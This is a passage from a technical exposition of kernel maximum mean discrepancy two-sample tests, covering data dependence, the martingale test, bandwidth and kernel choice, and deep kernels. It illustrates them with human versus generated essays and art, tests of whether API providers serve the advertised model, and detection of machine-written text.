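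Several images from one prompt, or several paintings by one artist, can have the same effect, depending on what the analyst wants to conclude. Random draws from AI-ArtBench are fine for testing whether its Baroque pictures differ from its generated ones, even if a handful of artists painted most of the Baroque ones. But for a conclusion about Baroque painting in general, 250 pictures by 30 artists are closer to 30 observations than to 250. Likewise, 200 images from a single prompt can support a conclusion about that prompt but provide little evidence about the generator's output on others.

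Dependence between the groups has the opposite effect. The school gave its students and the model the same prompts, so each student essay has a counterpart in the other group. The original labels always separate the two essays on a prompt, while a random shuffle often puts them in the same group. This makes the original groups look slightly more alike than the shuffled ones, so the test will tend to reject too rarely.

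Near-duplicates are an extreme case of this. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) took 200 images of a digit, added noise or a watermark to a copy of each, and compared the copies with the originals. Nearly all the p-values were 1.00, and the lowest was 0.85, even with noise as strong as the image itself. They interpret this as evidence that image artefacts don't cause false positives.

That conclusion would be wrong for this design, because exact copies always give a p-value of 1. Their biased squared MMD is zero, and every shuffle gives a value at least as high. The unbiased estimate for exact copies is −(2/m)(1 − s), where m is the number of images in each group and s is the average similarity within the group. With m = 200 and s = 0.6, that is −0.004, and Mukherjee and Chang report values of about −0.004 for all three digits at almost every noise level.

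If the two groups were independent samples from one distribution, the p-values would be spread between 0 and 1 instead of clustering at 1. The encoder may be insensitive to noise, since its training images included noisy ones, but this experiment could also have missed a modest effect. A better check would compare noisy images with clean versions of *different* images.

Duplicates within one group instead make false positives more likely if they come from data collection, such as when a painting appears twice in a museum's online archive. But if a model repeats itself across independent runs, the repetition is part of its distribution, and removing the repeats would hide a real difference.

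### Remedies for dependence

The simplest remedy is to keep one item per cluster, such as one essay per student or one image per prompt. The ordinary permutation test is then valid, provided the clusters are independent. But this discards data. In the example with ten students per group, only 20 of the 400 essays would remain.

Shuffling whole clusters keeps all the data. The analyst shuffles the labels among students, and all 20 of a student's essays take that student's label. The shuffled groups then contain the same clumps of similar essays as the original ones, so the clumps no longer look like evidence of a difference. These shuffles form a mathematical group, so the theorem by Hemerik and Goeman applies as long as the students are exchangeable. Twenty students can be split into two groups of ten in 92,378 ways, which is plenty. Six students can be split into two groups of three in only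 ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, no matter how many essays each student wrote.

For matched prompts, the analyst can flip a coin for each prompt and swap the labels of its two essays if the coin lands heads. This keeps the two essays in opposite groups, as they were originally. The procedure tests whether students and the model write the same kinds of essays *on each prompt*, which is probably what the school wants to know.

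None of these methods works for a single long sequence without natural clusters, such as the words of a document. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) discusses tests that detect made-up answers by comparing a language model's internal states as it processes a prompt with its states as it generates a response. The states of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) are strongly related, so they are not independent draws. For such data, *ASK-NN* points to the wild bootstrap, which Chwialkowski and colleagues adapted to kernel tests in 2014.

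The wild bootstrap leaves the items in order and multiplies their contributions to the statistic by random weights that average zero. The weights change gradually along the sequence, so neighbouring items get similar weights, which preserves the local dependence. Repeating the process many times gives an approximate null distribution. Unlike a permutation test, the method is valid only for long sequences in which the dependence fades with distance. The analyst must also choose how quickly the weights change.

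Zakharov and colleagues nevertheless assume in the theory for their own test, which counts nearest neighbours, that the points are independent. The test's score may still be useful for ranking responses by how suspicious they are, but the false-positive rate of its p-values isn't guaranteed on token data.

### A test without shuffling

Chatterjee and Ramdas avoid permutations by changing the statistic so that its null distribution is known in advance. Their martingale MMD test needs groups of equal size, n, and goes through the data one pair (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) at a time. At each step, it uses the earlier pairs to estimate the witness function, then measures how much higher that function is at x<sub>i</sub> than at y<sub>i</sub>. Written in terms of the kernel, the contribution of pair i is

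D<sub>i</sub> = (1/i) Σ<sub>j<i</sub> [k(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) − k(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>) − k(x<sub>j</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) + k(y<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>)]

If P = Q, the next contribution is zero on average, whatever the earlier data were. A running total with this property is called a martingale, and a gambler's winnings in a fair game are the standard example. The test statistic is the sum of the contributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares:

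η = Σ D<sub>i</sub> / √(Σ D<sub>i</sub>²)

For large samples under the null hypothesis, η approximately follows the standard normal distribution, regardless of the data or the kernel. This distribution doesn't depend on the eigenvalues that made a universal threshold impossible. At a level of 0.01, the test rejects if η is above 2.33.

Doing the calculation once instead of hundreds of times reduces the computing time, which still grows with the square of the sample size.

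Chatterjee and Ramdas compared the martingale test with other MMD tests on normal distributions with 10, 50 and 100 dimensions, whose means differed in five of those dimensions. The martingale test was slightly less powerful than the ordinary MMD test with 200 permutations. It did about as well as cross-MMD, an earlier permutation-free test that splits the data in half, and better than the linear-time shortcut and a related test that averages MMD over small blocks of data.

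The normal approximation also gives a weaker guarantee, because it is exact only in the limit, whereas a permutation test controls false positives at any sample size. In simulations with 200 items per group and up to 500 dimensions, the distribution of η closely matched the normal curve. The theory doesn't cover kernels whose bandwidth depends on the data, including those set by the median heuristic, although the simulations used that heuristic without any visible problem.

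This test is a poor fit for very small samples because η can't exceed √(n − 1) and therefore can't reach 2.33 with six or fewer items per group. The result also depends on the order of the data, because the test compares each pair only with earlier pairs. Analysts should therefore fix a random order before looking at any results, since trying several orders and reporting the best would raise the false-positive rate.

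The martingale test would save the school little time, because 500 shuffles of 400 essays take about 40 million additions, which a laptop can do in around a second. The test becomes more useful with tens of thousands of generated images per group, or when someone has to run a very large number of comparisons.

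## How does the bandwidth change what the test can detect?

The bandwidth can greatly change a permutation test's power, but it doesn't raise the false-positive rate if it is chosen without using the labels. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ gives two essays at distance r a similarity of exp(−r²/2σ²). The same 400 essays can produce a clear rejection at one bandwidth and a nonsignificant p-value at another.

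### Very narrow and very wide kernels

Suppose two of the school's essays are typically 14 units apart and the analyst sets σ to 1. A typical pair has a similarity of about 3 × 10<sup>−43</sup>, so in effect each essay resembles only itself. If σ shrinks to zero, the unbiased squared MMD is zero for the original labels and for every shuffle, so the p-value is 1.

When the bandwidth is close to zero, a few unusually close pairs determine the result. The test then effectively counts near-duplicates within and between the groups. This could help catch an image generator that keeps producing almost the same picture, but the test ignores most of the data.

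With a very large σ, every similarity is close to 1 and the kernel is approximately 1 − r²/2σ². Putting this into the formula for squared MMD cancels the ones and leaves

MMD² ≈ ‖mean of P − mean of Q‖² / σ²

The spread of each group drops out because the average squared distance between the groups includes both spreads, and subtracting the distances within the groups removes them. This leaves a comparison of the group means, the same comparison that a linear kernel makes. If the model's essays have the right average embedding but far too little variety, the difference will hardly affect a test with a very wide kernel.

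Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, point out that the table of similarities loses all relevant information when the bandwidth is extremely narrow or extremely wide, because its entries for different items become all 0 or all 1 respectively. But approaching the wide extreme does less damage to a permutation test. The test becomes a comparison of means, and it can still be powerful when the means differ, because dividing the original value and all the shuffled values by the same σ² doesn't change their order.

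The bandwidth σ of a Gaussian kernel determines how much weight the test gives to differences at each frequency. A ripple in the density that repeats every L units gets a weight of exp(−2π²σ²/L²) relative to the slowest waves. For a ripple that repeats every unit, halving the bandwidth from 1 to 0.5 raises the weight from three billionths to 0.007, and halving it again raises the weight to 0.29. A narrow kernel therefore keeps fine differences that a wide one smooths away, but it also gives weight to many frequencies at which the distributions may not differ and the samples contribute only noise.

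### Why a larger MMD need not mean more power

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, derive the exact squared MMD between two normal distributions with the same covariance. In one dimension, if both have variance s² and their means are d apart, it is

MMD² = [2σ / √(σ² + 2s²)] × [1 − exp(−d² / (2(σ² + 2s²)))]

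With s = d = 1, this gives about 0.031 at σ = 0.1, 0.177 at σ = 1 and 0.010 at σ = 10. We can't rank the bandwidths by these values alone, because the test depends on how far the original value stands out from the shuffled values, which also change with the bandwidth.

The table below shows each squared MMD divided by the approximate standard deviation of the shuffled values, for groups of 50. Rejecting at the 0.01 level requires an observed statistic roughly three to four standard deviations above zero. The last two columns repeat the calculation for two distributions with the same mean but variances of 1 and 4.

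| Bandwidth | Means 1 apart: squared MMD | In standard deviations | Variances 1 and 4: squared MMD | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 2.8 | 0.017 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 10.9 | 0.094 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 14.2 | 0.0006 | 0.5 |

For the difference in means, the widest kernel gives the smallest squared MMD, but that value stands out the most from those computed on shuffled data, because the shuffled values hardly vary. For the difference in variance, the same kernel is almost useless, although one distribution is twice as spread out as the other. No single bandwidth is best for both. An analyst who picks the bandwidth with the largest MMD would choose σ = 1 here, which is sensible for the variance but not quite the best choice for the mean.

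Even with the bandwidth fixed, the size of the MMD does not reliably indicate the test's power. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) built pairs of distributions in 30 dimensions that all had a squared MMD of exactly 0.005 under a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. They varied only how similar the items within each distribution were to one another. With 50 items per group, the typical p-value fell as the items became more alike, because the MMD values from shuffled data varied less. They present this as a pattern in their constructed examples, not as a general law.

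### The median heuristic

Most analysts don't know in advance what kind of difference to expect, so they use the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth σ to the median distance between pairs of points. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, the distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so σ = 1.5.

This rule avoids both extremes, since a pair at the median distance always has a similarity of exp(−½), or 0.607. It also adjusts to the scale of the embeddings. If every embedding were multiplied by ten, the median distance would grow tenfold and the test would give the same result.

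Papers define the median bandwidth differently. Garreau and colleagues take the median *squared* distance, halve it and use the square root. This makes the bandwidth smaller than the median distance by a factor of about 1.4, and lowers the similarity of a pair at the median distance from 0.607 to 0.368. They note that some authors skip the halving. Reddi and colleagues use the median distance itself but leave out the 2 in the kernel's formula, which has the same effect as halving. Anyone repeating a published test at "the median bandwidth" therefore needs to check the kernel's formula as well as the rule for choosing the bandwidth.

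The median also depends on which pairs are most common. Suppose a museum compares 200 paintings with 2,000 generated images. About 83% of all pairs then consist of two generated images, and fewer than 1% consist of two paintings, so the spread of the generated images largely determines the bandwidth. Garreau and colleagues show that as the samples grow, the median approaches a fixed value that depends on the proportions of the two groups.

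Pooling different kinds of work has a similar effect. In their 2025 art comparison, Mukherjee and Chang combined ten styles, so about nine in ten pairs of pictures mixed two styles. If pictures tend to be further apart across styles than within one, the median distance reflects the gaps between styles. A kernel that wide could easily smooth over a subtle difference within Baroque or Impressionism. Comparing one style at a time, as they did in 2026, brings the bandwidth closer to the scale of such differences.

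### When theory supports the median

There is good evidence for using the median when the distributions differ in their means. Garreau and colleagues compared it with the bandwidth that maximises a theoretical measure of power, using pairs of one-dimensional normal distributions. When the means were far apart, the two bandwidths were almost identical. The researchers could not explain this and called it a remarkable coincidence. They also found that, as the sample grew, the p-value would shrink about as fast with the median as with the optimised bandwidth.

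When the variances differed, the median gave a bandwidth that was too wide for the scale of the change. With the full MMD statistic, the resulting loss of power was small for modest differences in variance and grew for larger ones. Garreau and colleagues suspect that the median is too wide for many problems in which the distributions are not well separated, which is when an analyst most needs power.

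In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) studied tests for differences in means between high-dimensional distributions. They proved that, under certain conditions, the MMD test's power in large samples does not depend on the bandwidth once it exceeds the median heuristic's choice. In that range, the MMD test is as powerful as the energy distance test and specialised tests that compare only means. They call this a "free lunch" because the MMD test can also detect other differences given enough data.

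The median heuristic does not always give the best bandwidth for detecting differences in means. Reddi and colleagues showed this by replacing the normal distributions with Laplace distributions and using a Laplace kernel, exp(−r/γ), where γ is the bandwidth. In their simulations, bandwidths proportional to the number of dimensions, or to its square, gave more power than the median heuristic. According to their theory, this is because squared MMD shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added when the median heuristic sets the bandwidth, but only in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions at the best bandwidth.

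Part of the problem seems to be that the kernel and the median heuristic measure distance differently. In the derivation, the kernel adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, a total that grows in proportion to d. The median heuristic uses straight-line distance, which grows only with √d. A median of the kernel's distances would also have grown in proportion to d, the rate the theory recommends. The example is therefore a good reason to compute the median with the kernel's own distance, but weaker evidence against using a median at all.

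### What many dimensions do

A bandwidth that works well in one dimension can be far too small in high dimensions. Take two normal distributions in 100 dimensions with a variance of 1 in every coordinate and means that are 1 apart. With σ = 1, the squared MMD is about 4 × 10<sup>−25</sup>, compared with 0.177 in one dimension, because two typical points are about 14 apart and the kernel is almost zero at that distance. Setting σ to this typical distance raises the squared MMD to about 0.003.

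The median heuristic makes that adjustment automatically, but in many dimensions it makes the kernel behave much like a very wide one, so the test mainly compares means. This happens because distances between random points in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal. In 1,024 dimensions, the distance between two draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 45, with a standard deviation of about 1. With σ set to the median distance, around 95% of the similarities fall between 0.58 and 0.63. Over that narrow range, the exponential curve is almost a straight line in the squared distance, as it is with a very wide kernel.

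Real embeddings usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and they form clusters. Both widen the range of pairwise distances, which an analyst can check with a histogram. If nearly all the distances are within a few per cent of the median, the Gaussian kernel is close to linear on those data.

Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, measured how often the test detects a difference when it uses the median bandwidth, with 50 items per group in 50 dimensions and a significance level of 0.05. When the means differed by 0.21 in every coordinate, the test detected the difference in 91.2% of trials. When the means were equal and one group had 10% more variance, it did so in only 7.1%, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. Adding a 4% difference in variance to the difference in means lowered the detection rate to 88.6%.

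Squared MMD adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. When one group is more spread out, its items are less similar to one another, while items in the tighter group are more similar. Relative to the between-group average, one within-group average falls and the other rises, so their sum hardly changes and the test can miss the difference. Song and Chen propose a statistic that measures the two changes separately, so that they can't cancel. In their simulations, it was far more powerful than the MMD test against differences in variance and about as powerful against differences in means.

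This weakness matters for generated content because people often worry that a model's output is close to the human average but less varied. In high dimensions, that difference resembles the case where the median bandwidth performs worst.

Power can also fall with dimension when only the means differ. Reddi and colleagues argue that this was hidden in earlier simulations because the problem became easier as dimensions were added. For example, Gretton and colleagues moved the mean by the same amount in every coordinate, so the total distance between the distributions kept growing and power fell only slowly. Reddi and colleagues instead moved the mean in just one coordinate, which keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart, constant. Power then fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, and the median gave the best results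 for normal distributions.

The shrinking value of MMD, to which they attribute the loss of power, can't be the whole explanation. Their own formulas show that widening the bandwidth beyond the median also makes MMD smaller, and the 2015 paper proved that this doesn't reduce power against differences in means. Power depends on the ratio of signal to noise. Each extra coordinate adds noise, which in a nearly linear test grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Going from 64 dimensions to 1,024 would multiply the noise by four, so the test would need about four times as many items to detect a shift of the same size. This assumes that the extra dimensions contain only noise. If they contain further differences between human and generated work, as extra encoder features may, power could rise instead.

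### Experiments in which the median does badly

Zhou and colleagues varied the bandwidth over a twentyfold range and found that power was highest at a bandwidth well below the median. Each trial compared 150 items per group from two normal distributions in two dimensions, at a significance level of 0.05.

| Bandwidth, as a multiple of the median | Power of the MMD test |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.792 |
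| 0.3 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.330 |
| 2 | 0.037 |

These figures come from a closeness test, which rejects only when the distributions are further apart than a chosen tolerance, rather than from a test of whether they are equal. Zhou and colleagues set the tolerance using a reference pair whose means were 0.20 apart and whose variance was 0.30. The tested pair had the same gap between its means but a variance of 0.10, so its distributions overlapped less.

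The design helps explain the collapse at twice the median. A very wide kernel compares only means, and the gap between means is the same in both pairs, so the tested pair looks no further apart than the reference pair. An ordinary two-sample test would not fail for this reason, because the tested pair's means differ. The table shows that wide kernels discard information about spread, but it does not show that 0.3 times the median is a better default for testing equality.

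Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, report an equally large effect in an ordinary two-sample test. They compared two groups of 100 items. Each item had 1,000 coordinates, and a tenth of the coordinates had a different variance in one group. At a level of 0.05, the standard MMD test had a power of 10.1% when the median heuristic set the bandwidth. When they set the bandwidth parameter to 100, power rose to 96.6%.

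Cui and colleagues call this *inflating* the bandwidth, and explain that a large bandwidth reduces the test to one based on squared distances. Such a test compares only means, which were equal in this experiment, so it could not have detected the difference.

The experiment's kernel is exp(−r²/σ), with σ in place of the usual 2σ². With 1,000 coordinates, the typical squared distance is about 2,000, so setting σ to 100 gives a typical pair a similarity of about exp(−20), or two billionths, which makes the kernel very narrow. It is still wider than the median setting if that setting used the median distance, about 45, but narrower if it used the median squared distance, about 2,000. In the second case, power rose because the kernel became narrower, in line with the other results on variance. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of bandwidth can determine whether the test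 detects a difference, but poor evidence that a wider kernel is better.

One proposed remedy keeps only the directions of variation that the sample can estimate reliably. With a single direction, the test's power against a difference in variance barely changed across the three bandwidth settings, but at the median bandwidth it had almost no power against differences in means, rejecting in about 5% of trials. Choosing the number of directions from the data largely fixed this loss of power. Other tests combine several bandwidths.

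### Checking half and twice the median

Repeating each test at half and at twice the median bandwidth would help check Mukherjee and Chang's digit and art results. For two pictures separated by the median distance, the similarity is 0.607 at the median bandwidth, 0.135 at half of it and 0.882 at twice. All three values are well away from 0 and 1, so the test should still detect a strong difference at each bandwidth.

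Agreement between the three tests would show that a rejection does not depend on one particular setting. Agreement could show little more than that on the digits, which the encoder had learned to separate. When power is close to 100%, one bandwidth could be much worse than another without changing any decision. The same applies to art if human and generated pictures differ strongly in their average embedding, because the test can detect such a difference over a wide range of bandwidths.

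When tests at several bandwidths all fail to reject, their agreement can be misleading. Consider a version of Song and Chen's experiment with independent coordinates, in which one group again has 10% more variance. With 50 items per group and 50 dimensions, the expected squared MMD is only 0.04 standard deviations above zero when the bandwidth is twice the median, 0.15 at the median and 0.5 at half the median. All three tests would usually fail to reject, and an analyst might be reassured by their agreement. Even at a quarter of the median, the expected value is only about 0.9 standard deviations above zero, so detecting a difference like this reliably requires more data or a different statistic.

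A more informative check would cover a wider range of bandwidths, perhaps from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, and use samples small enough that the test sometimes misses the difference. It would also include subtle, known differences. For instance, the analyst could take two sets of human Baroque paintings and remove the most unusual tenth from one of them. The rejection rates would then show which bandwidths can detect a loss of variety, which a comparison of 3s with 8s cannot show. These runs are meant for studying the test, not for picking the most favourable p-value.

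### Unit-length embeddings and CMMD's fixed bandwidth

Many analysts rescale embeddings to length 1, so that only their direction matters. The squared distance between two embeddings is then 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 for identical directions, 1 for an angle of 60 degrees, 1.41 for a right angle and at most 2, for opposite directions. A bandwidth much larger than 2 therefore always gives a nearly linear kernel.

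CMMD, a score for image generators that applies MMD to CLIP embeddings, uses a fixed bandwidth of 10. This keeps the scores of different generators comparable, but it puts every kernel value between 0.980 and 1 when the embeddings have unit length. The kernel is then within 0.0002 of 0.99 + c/100, where c is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The constant cancels, so the squared MMD is very nearly the squared distance between the two mean embeddings, divided by 100.

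The result depends on the rescaling. If the embeddings kept their original lengths and were typically about 10 apart, the same bandwidth would be close to the median distance and the kernel would not be nearly linear.

A nearly linear kernel is less limited on unit-length embeddings than on embeddings of varying length. Tightly bunched unit vectors have a mean of length close to 1, whereas vectors that point in many directions partly cancel and have a shorter mean. The total variance is exactly 1 minus the squared length of the mean. If a generator's images vary too little around the right central direction, the mean of their embeddings will therefore be too long, and a comparison of means can detect that.

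A test that compares only mean embeddings can still miss differences in the kind of variety. Suppose the human images form two equal clusters, 45 degrees to the left and right of a central direction, and the generated images form two equal clusters 45 degrees above and below it. The groups have no images in common, but their mean embeddings are identical.

The median distance in this example is 1. With a bandwidth of 1, 200 images per group and a significance level of 0.01, the test would reject almost every time. With a bandwidth of 10, it would reject only about 2% of the time. The kernel is still characteristic, so the test would detect the difference with enough data, but it would need about 1,600 images per group to have a 50% chance of rejecting.

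## Which kernel should be used, and how can it be chosen without invalidating the test?

The Gaussian kernel is the usual default, but no kernel is the most powerful against every difference, and the analyst doesn't know in advance how the human and generated data differ. Trying several kernels and reporting the lowest p-value produces too many false positives. Some methods use the data to choose a kernel without invalidating the test, and in one recent benchmark they raised power from about 5% to over 90%.

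### What different kernels can detect

In the table, r is the distance between two embeddings and d is the number of values in each.

| Kernel | Similarity of x and y | Differences it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·y | Means only |
| Polynomial of degree 3 (KID) | (x·y/d + 1)³ | The first three moments |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) | Any, but fine detail gets very little weight |
| Laplace | exp(−r/γ) | Any, with more weight on fine detail |
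| Hamming | Number of positions with the same token | How often each token appears at each position |

KID's kernel also compares third moments, which describe how lopsided a distribution is. It still can't distinguish the Gaussian and Laplace distributions in the earlier example, because both are symmetric. A polynomial kernel of degree four could.

The Laplace kernel is characteristic, like the Gaussian, but it preserves much more of the fine-scale difference between distributions. In one dimension with a bandwidth of 1, the Laplace kernel gives a fluctuation with period 1 a weight of 0.025 relative to the lowest frequencies, compared with three billionths for the Gaussian. A bandwidth that is too wide therefore does less harm with the Laplace kernel, but the kernel also retains more noise.

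### A kernel for strings of tokens

The Hamming kernel needs no encoder, because it compares two texts token by token. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used it to check whether companies that sell access to a language model are running the model they advertise. A company might quantise the model (store its weights less precisely) to save money, or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Either would change the distribution of the output.

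Their kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token, and gives a score of zero if the completions answer different prompts. For a single prompt, the squared MMD then works out as

MMD² = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> (P<sub>i</sub>(v) − Q<sub>i</sub>(v))²

where P<sub>i</sub>(v) and Q<sub>i</sub>(v) are the probabilities that the two models put token v at position i. This is a comparison of token frequencies, so the kernel isn't characteristic. If one model answers "red apple" or "green pear" with equal probability, and another answers "red pear" or "green apple", the distance is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

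Gao and colleagues compared the Hamming kernel with two kernels that can distinguish any two distributions, given enough data. The one-hot kernel is 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts every string of tokens that the completions share. The experiments used 25 prompts, each with a Wikipedia passage for a model to continue for up to 50 tokens, and a significance level of 0.05. With an average of ten completions per prompt from each source, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, higher than the tests using the other two kernels. The one-hot kernel did badly on long completions because a model rarely writes the same 50 tokens twice.

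That median covers three levels of quantisation and a watermark, so it is hardly affected by the much lower power for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In other experiments, the test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as differing from the weights Meta released.

The Hamming kernel would be much less suitable for the school. With only one student essay per prompt, it would give every pair of student essays a similarity of zero, whatever they said. An extra word in the first line would also shift every later token out of position. The kernel works well for versions of one model, which often begin their answers the same way. Its success there shows that a kernel suited to the likely differences can need far fewer items than a characteristic one.

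### Linear and Gaussian kernels on digits and art

Mukherjee and Chang repeated some of their tests with a linear kernel. For the digits, their program picks the pair with the smallest squared MMD (0 and 7) and runs 100 trials at each sample size, with a significance level of 0.01.

| Images per group | Linear kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 7 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

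With five images per group, the small number of possible splits limits both kernels, but the linear kernel still does better by more than chance would explain. Halving or doubling the Gaussian bandwidth made less difference, and rejection rates at that size were between 0.68 and 0.75.

This result makes sense given the encoder. LeNet-5 identifies a digit from weighted sums of the 84 numbers in the embedding, so training pushes the average embeddings of different digits apart. A linear kernel compares those averages, while a Gaussian kernel is also affected by noise from features that don't help distinguish the digits.

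Mukherjee and Chang kept the Gaussian kernel because it is characteristic and can detect differences in shape as well as in mean. This seems reasonable, since it required at most one or two extra images per group. But the experiment can't show any benefit from the Gaussian kernel, because every pair of groups differs in mean.

For art, each reported figure is the number of images per group at which the test first rejected in 95% of trials, taking the largest number across the settings tried. The three bandwidths were half the median, the median and twice the median.

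| Human art compared with | Setting varied | Realism | Renaissance | Post-Impressionism | All styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Linear or Gaussian kernel | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion | Three bandwidths | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Latent Diffusion | Linear or Gaussian kernel | 10 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Latent Diffusion | Three bandwidths | 8 | 6 | 8 | 16 |

In the kernel rows, a linear kernel needs no more than six images per group to distinguish human art from Stable Diffusion's, so the two differ strongly in their average embeddings. The high rejection rates in the main art comparisons are therefore not evidence that the generator's pictures are less varied than human ones or differ in any other way beyond the average. The rows don't show which of the two kernels needed more images.

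### Why the best of ten kernels is not a valid test

Suppose the two distributions are identical and an analyst tests them with ten kernels at a significance level of 0.05. If the ten results were independent, the probability of at least one rejection would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. At a level of 0.01, it would be 9.6%. The results are correlated because all ten tests use the same data. This usually lowers the false-positive rate, but it can still be several times the significance level.

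Choosing the kernel with the largest MMD causes the same problem as choosing among ten p-values. So does looking at a plot of the embeddings, coloured by source, and choosing a kernel that suits the visible gap. Mukherjee and Chang avoided this problem in their kernel comparison by reporting both results and keeping the Gaussian kernel, even though the linear kernel had done better on the digits.

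One valid remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of kernels. It is too strict when the kernels are similar, because it treats near-copies of the same test as separate chances of a false positive.

A better remedy is to repeat the choice of kernel in every shuffle:

1. Compute a standardised squared MMD with each of the ten kernels and record the highest.
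2. Shuffle the labels, compute all ten again and record the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Find the p-value from the rank of the original maximum among the shuffled maxima.

The maximum of the ten values is itself a statistic, so the usual argument for permutation tests applies to it. Each shuffle's maximum is also taken over ten values, which raises the threshold by the right amount. If the ten kernels give nearly identical results, the threshold hardly rises. Without standardising, the kernel whose values have the largest scale would nearly always be chosen.

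### Learning a kernel on half of the data

The analyst can also choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest. With 200 essays per group, the school could use 100 student essays and 100 model essays to select a kernel, then use that kernel in an ordinary permutation test on the other 200 essays. The selection can be as thorough as the school likes, because it doesn't use the labels of the test essays. But the school must use a single split, because trying several random splits and reporting the best result would invalidate the test.

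To choose well, the analyst needs an estimate of the power each kernel would have. Sutherland and colleagues proposed one in 2017, and Liu and colleagues used it in 2020 to train kernels built from neural networks. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, set out the reasoning. When the distributions differ, the estimated squared MMD is approximately normally distributed around its true value, with a standard deviation of σ/√n for n items per group. If the test rejects when the estimate exceeds r/n, its power is approximately

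Φ( √n MMD²/σ − r/(√n σ) )

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. As n grows, the first term increases and the second shrinks, so for large samples power depends mainly on the ratio

J = MMD²/σ

The analyst computes J on the training half and picks the kernel with the highest value. The standard deviation in J is the one that applies when the distributions differ, not the spread of the shuffled values. Programs usually add a small constant to the estimated variance so that a kernel can't get a huge score merely because that variance is close to zero.

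The ratio J leaves out the test's threshold, so it can be misleading with small samples. For example, two kernels might both have a squared MMD of 0.01 and a σ of 0.1, which gives each a J of 0.1. With 200 items per group, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.007. If the first kernel's threshold is 0.0014 and the second's is 0.023, their powers are about 89% and 3%. With 2,000 items per group, the thresholds shrink tenfold and both powers exceed 99.9%. Maximising J is therefore a good rule for large samples, but not always for a few dozen paintings.

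### Deep kernels

The simplest use of this criterion is to pick the best bandwidth from a list. Liu and colleagues went further with a deep kernel, which passes the data through a trainable neural network before comparing them:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here φ is the network, κ and q are Gaussian kernels, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network, both bandwidths and ε to maximise J. A Gaussian kernel weights all directions in the embedding equally, but the network can stretch the directions in which human and generated text differ and compress the others. The q factor applies to the original embeddings, so the kernel can still distinguish two items that the network maps to the same point.

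Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit on answers written by people or by ChatGPT. They treated each sentence as one item and trained on 3,100 paragraphs. The test had 26% power with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was optimised, and 92% with a deep kernel. Sentences from the same paragraph aren't independent, so shuffling them individually could inflate both figures. Still, the gap is wide enough to be strong evidence that learning features can help far more than tuning a bandwidth.

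### Why training became unstable with several language models

The deep kernel did much worse when the training text came from several language models. Its squared MMD kept rising during training, but the variance rose sharply too, and power fell.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the term in squared MMD for the average similarity within the machine-written group. Maximising J trains the network to place all the machine-written sentences close together. This is fairly easy if one model wrote them all, but ChatGPT and a small open model have different styles. To make their sentences look alike, the network has to learn contrived rules, which it also applies to human sentences. Some human sentences end up far from the others, so the similarities within the human group also become more variable.

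Their method, MMD-MP, removes that term from the training objective. It maximises

E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

divided by the standard deviation of its own estimate, where x is human text and y is machine text. The network now has to bring human sentences together and push machine sentences away from them, but the machine sentences can form as many clusters as they like. Only the training changes. The test itself still uses the full squared MMD with shuffled labels, so removing the term doesn't affect the false-positive rate.

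The table gives the power of each method with 1,000 training paragraphs. GPT3-S, Neo-S and Neo-L are other language models, and GPT2-S and GPT2-M are two sizes of GPT-2.

| Source of machine-written text | Deep kernel | MMD-MP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| ChatGPT, Neo-S | 74.2% | 85.3% |
| ChatGPT, GPT3-S | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT, GPT2-S, GPT2-M | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| ChatGPT, Neo-S, GPT3-S | 77.8% | 85.5% |
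| ChatGPT, Neo-S, Neo-L | 63.2% | 79.7% |

The deep kernel and MMD-MP objectives give almost the same power when the generated text comes from one model. MMD-MP's average advantage grows to about 8 percentage points with two models and 14 with three. More training data narrows the gap. With 3,100 paragraphs from ChatGPT and Neo-S, the deep kernel reached 86.4% power and MMD-MP 89.6%. The instability therefore seems to be worst when the network has few examples of each style.

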